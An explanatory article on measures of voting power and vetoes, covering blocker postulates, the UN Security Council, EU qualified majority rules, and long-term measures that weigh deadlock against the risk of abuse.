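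A veto also doesn't guarantee its holder a fair share of any improvement. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) describes Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 model, in which a legislature proposes a policy and an executive can only accept or veto it. In the office, suppose that Lena makes the proposals and only Ruth has a veto. Lena can propose just under 22 degrees, and Ruth will accept it although it is barely better for her than 18.

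Ruth would do much better if they were dividing money. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) studies groups that repeatedly divide a dollar, where only some members have a veto. If nobody's behaviour depends on what happened before, the veto players take the whole dollar, so a veto that only some people hold can give them power over everyone else. Patient players can sustain more equal divisions by responding to past behaviour, but these divisions can collapse if a veto player can make and receive secret payments.

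### How much credit should a blocker get?

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022), by Abizadeh and the mathematician Adrian Vetta, proposes five conditions for how any sensible measure of voting power should treat a *blocker*, their term for a voter with a veto. Two of the conditions are weaker versions of others.

The *subadditivity* conditions limit how much power a bloc should have. Under the strong version, the power of a bloc that includes a blocker should not exceed the sum of its members' separate powers. The argument is that a blocker can already defeat a proposal by voting no, so allies add nothing to its power to block. The weak version covers only blocs made up entirely of blockers. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails even the weak version. Under unanimity among three voters, their separate powers sum to 3/4, but they have a power of 1 when they vote as a bloc.

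The Shapley–Shubik index passes the weak version but fails the strong one. In the committee where decisions need the agreement of Ruth and at least one of the two other members, the index gives Ruth 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. If Ruth and Omar form a bloc, they control every decision, so their combined power rises from 5/6 to 1.

The *minimum-power* conditions require that if some group of k voters can pass a proposal, any blocker among them has at least 1/k of a dictator's power. The weak version applies only if all k are blockers. Under unanimity among ten voters, the minimum is 1/10, but each voter's Penrose–Banzhaf power is 1/512.

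Under the *added-blocker* condition, a new voter with a veto shouldn't change the ratio between the existing voters' powers to get proposals passed. Suppose Sam gets a veto in the committee where Ruth already has one. The ratio of Ruth's Penrose–Banzhaf power to Omar's stays at 3, but the ratio of their Shapley–Shubik indices rises from 4 to 5.

| Condition | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Recursive Measure |
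|---|---|---|---|
| Strong subadditivity | fails | fails | passes |
| Weak subadditivity | fails | passes | passes |
| Strong minimum power | fails | passes | passes |
| Weak minimum power | fails | passes | passes |
| Added blocker | passes | fails | passes |

Abizadeh and Vetta proposed the Recursive Measure themselves, so it is less impressive that it passes all five. It gives full credit to a pivotal voter and none to a voter on the losing side. A voter on the winning side who isn't pivotal gets partial credit, which depends on how often she would become pivotal if other members of that side switched one by one. The partial credit raises each voter's power under unanimity among three from 1/4 to 5/12, and under majority rule from 1/2 to 2/3.

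The totals are then 1.25 for unanimity and 2 for majority rule, so majority rule still scores higher. The conditions correct how a measure scores people who can block, but the score still doesn't depend on what they block, so Lena's veto over losing her stations and Ruth's veto over sharing hers would score the same.

### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can defeat it by voting no. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) points out that this rule can be described without mentioning vetoes, as long as nobody abstains. Each permanent member gets seven votes, each elected member gets one, and a resolution needs 39 to pass. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes between them.

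With no abstentions, the Council's members can vote in 32,768 combinations, and a resolution passes in 848 of them, so the Council's power to act is 2.6%. If any nine votes were enough, it would be 30.4%. The table compares individual members under the two rules.

| | Permanent member now | Elected member now | Any member, without vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent action | 100% | 9.9% | 30.2% |
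| Power to initiate action | 2.7% | 0.3% | 13.2% |
| Chance of being pivotal | 5.2% | 0.5% | 18.3% |
| Goal-attainment power (bits) | 0.004 | −0.07 | −0.36 |

Without vetoes, even the permanent members would be far more able to get resolutions passed. Yet everyone's goal-attainment power would fall, and P would drop from −3.95 to −4.27, for the same reason as in the committee of five. An AI system that used P to compare the two rules could therefore recommend keeping the vetoes because they make it so predictable that resolutions will fail. With an exponent of 1.1, P would be higher without vetoes.

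These percentages understate how often the real Council can act, partly because a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. They are more useful for comparing rules. Until 1965 the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, which gave it a power to act of 2.8%. Coleman found that this rule nearly immobilised the Council and that enlargement reduced its power further. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) reports that, by the Banzhaf index, enlargement made elected members more powerful and permanent members less powerful. An elected member's chance of being pivotal rose from 0.49% to 0.51%, even though the Council became less able to act.

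*Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* compares two ways of weakening the vetoes in the UN Security Council. It uses an index that divides power equally within each smallest group able to pass a resolution, then sums the squares of the members' shares. The index falls from 0.081 under the current rule to 0.075 if only four of the five permanent members must agree, and to 0.071 if a sixth permanent member is added and five of the six must agree. The second reform therefore spreads power more evenly, but it does less to end deadlock, because it would raise the power to act only to 9.1%, compared with 15.5% under the first.

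### The Council of the European Union

The EU Council decides many questions by *qualified majority*, which requires 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, calculate that 13.2% of all combinations of states can pass a proposal, which is a measure of the Council's power to act. A Franco-German working group has recommended requiring 60% of the states and 60% of the population. This would lower the population threshold but raise the number of states needed to 17, and the share of combinations that can pass a proposal would fall to 8.4%.

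Requiring 14 states and 61% of the population would raise the Council's power to act to 20.8%, and no state's Shapley–Shubik index would change by more than 3.5% of its current value. With 13 states and 57%, the power to act would be 30.1%, and no index would change by more than 5.5%. Petróczy and Csató find that every rule that would give the Council more power to act than the present one is bad for either most states or the states where most people live. But they compare shares of power, and a state with a slightly smaller share could still influence more decisions if the Council acted more often.

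EU foreign policy decisions generally require unanimity. By the coin-toss calculation, the power to act is then one in 134 million. This figure is not a forecast, because governments negotiate until nobody objects, though they don't always succeed. In September 2026, eleven member states, including France and Germany, called for limits on foreign policy vetoes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. In their letter, they warned that a consensus which prevents common action would leave the EU with "legitimacy but no strength". They proposed more use of qualified majorities and of constructive abstention, which lets a state stay out of a decision without blocking it.

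### Deadlock or protection?

Leech recounts an earlier dispute, from the negotiations that created the International Monetary Fund. The United States expected to hold 33% of the votes and wanted major decisions to require 80%. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities. He argued that the higher threshold would limit the Americans' power to make changes as much as it would increase their power to block them. For example, gold-producing countries might be able to block a change in the gold value of the dollar that the United States wanted.

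Coleman's formulas support Keynes. For any member with a veto, the power to initiate action is A/(1 − A), where A is the body's power to act, so this power shrinks as the body becomes less able to act. Leech calculated that with an 85% threshold, every member's power is close to zero on all the measures, except for the United States' power to prevent action.

The Americans wanted their veto anyway because they didn't trust the new institutions, which may have been reasonable. Coleman's power to act counts harmful and useful decisions alike, so a body that could only rob its members might score highly. Someone who expects to be robbed will gladly give up some of their power to initiate action for a veto. On this view, totals undervalue checks because they count every decision a veto blocks as a loss, including the abuses.

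The opposite view is that a low score correctly reflects the harm of deadlock. A veto protects the status quo, which may leave some people with very little power. Omar and Lena, with two stations each, get nothing from a rule that prevents abuses by majorities. A deadlocked body also can't defend its members against outsiders or disasters. The disagreement is mostly about which proposals are likely to come up, which can't be calculated from the voting rule alone.

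### Adding the risk of abuse

One way to include abuses is to measure power over time, as Heitzig and Potham do with their long-term total, L. With its remaining settings at 1, L depends on powerlessness, 2^(−P), summed over all future rounds, with each successive round discounted by another factor of γ. A lower sum means a higher L. For the three-member committee, each round adds, before discounting, 2.667 under majority rule, 2.824 under unanimity and 4.5 under dictatorship.

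Suppose that under majority rule there is a chance q in each round that a majority hands permanent control to one member. Under unanimity, somebody always vetoes this. Majority rule is slightly better in every round until the takeover, and much worse afterwards. The two rules have the same L when

q = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (2.824 − 2.667)/(4.5 − 2.824)

This gives a q of about 1% if γ is 0.9, and about 0.1% if γ is 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight. If the risk of abuse is any greater, L is higher under unanimity. Majority rule can therefore lose its lead in the committee of three even when abuse is rare, so a total that takes the future into account can favour checks.

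The result depends on what else might happen. If a dictatorship has a one-in-ten chance of ending in each round, after which majority rule returns, the threshold for q at γ = 0.9 rises from 1% to about 2%. Emergencies can have a larger effect. Suppose that in one round in ten, somebody tries to seize permanent control from outside the voting process, and the committee can stop this only by passing a proposal. If members vote by coin toss, the committee fails to act half the time under majority rule and seven times in eight under unanimity, which raises the threshold to about 6%. But if all three members recognise the emergency and vote yes, the veto doesn't stop the committee from acting, and the threshold returns to 1%.

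L can account for both abuse and deadlock, provided someone supplies the probabilities. The chance of abuse is especially hard to estimate where checks already exist, because people who expect a veto seldom propose a takeover. An AI system that learned from the record of a country with strong checks could conclude that abuse is unlikely and that the checks only slow everyone down.
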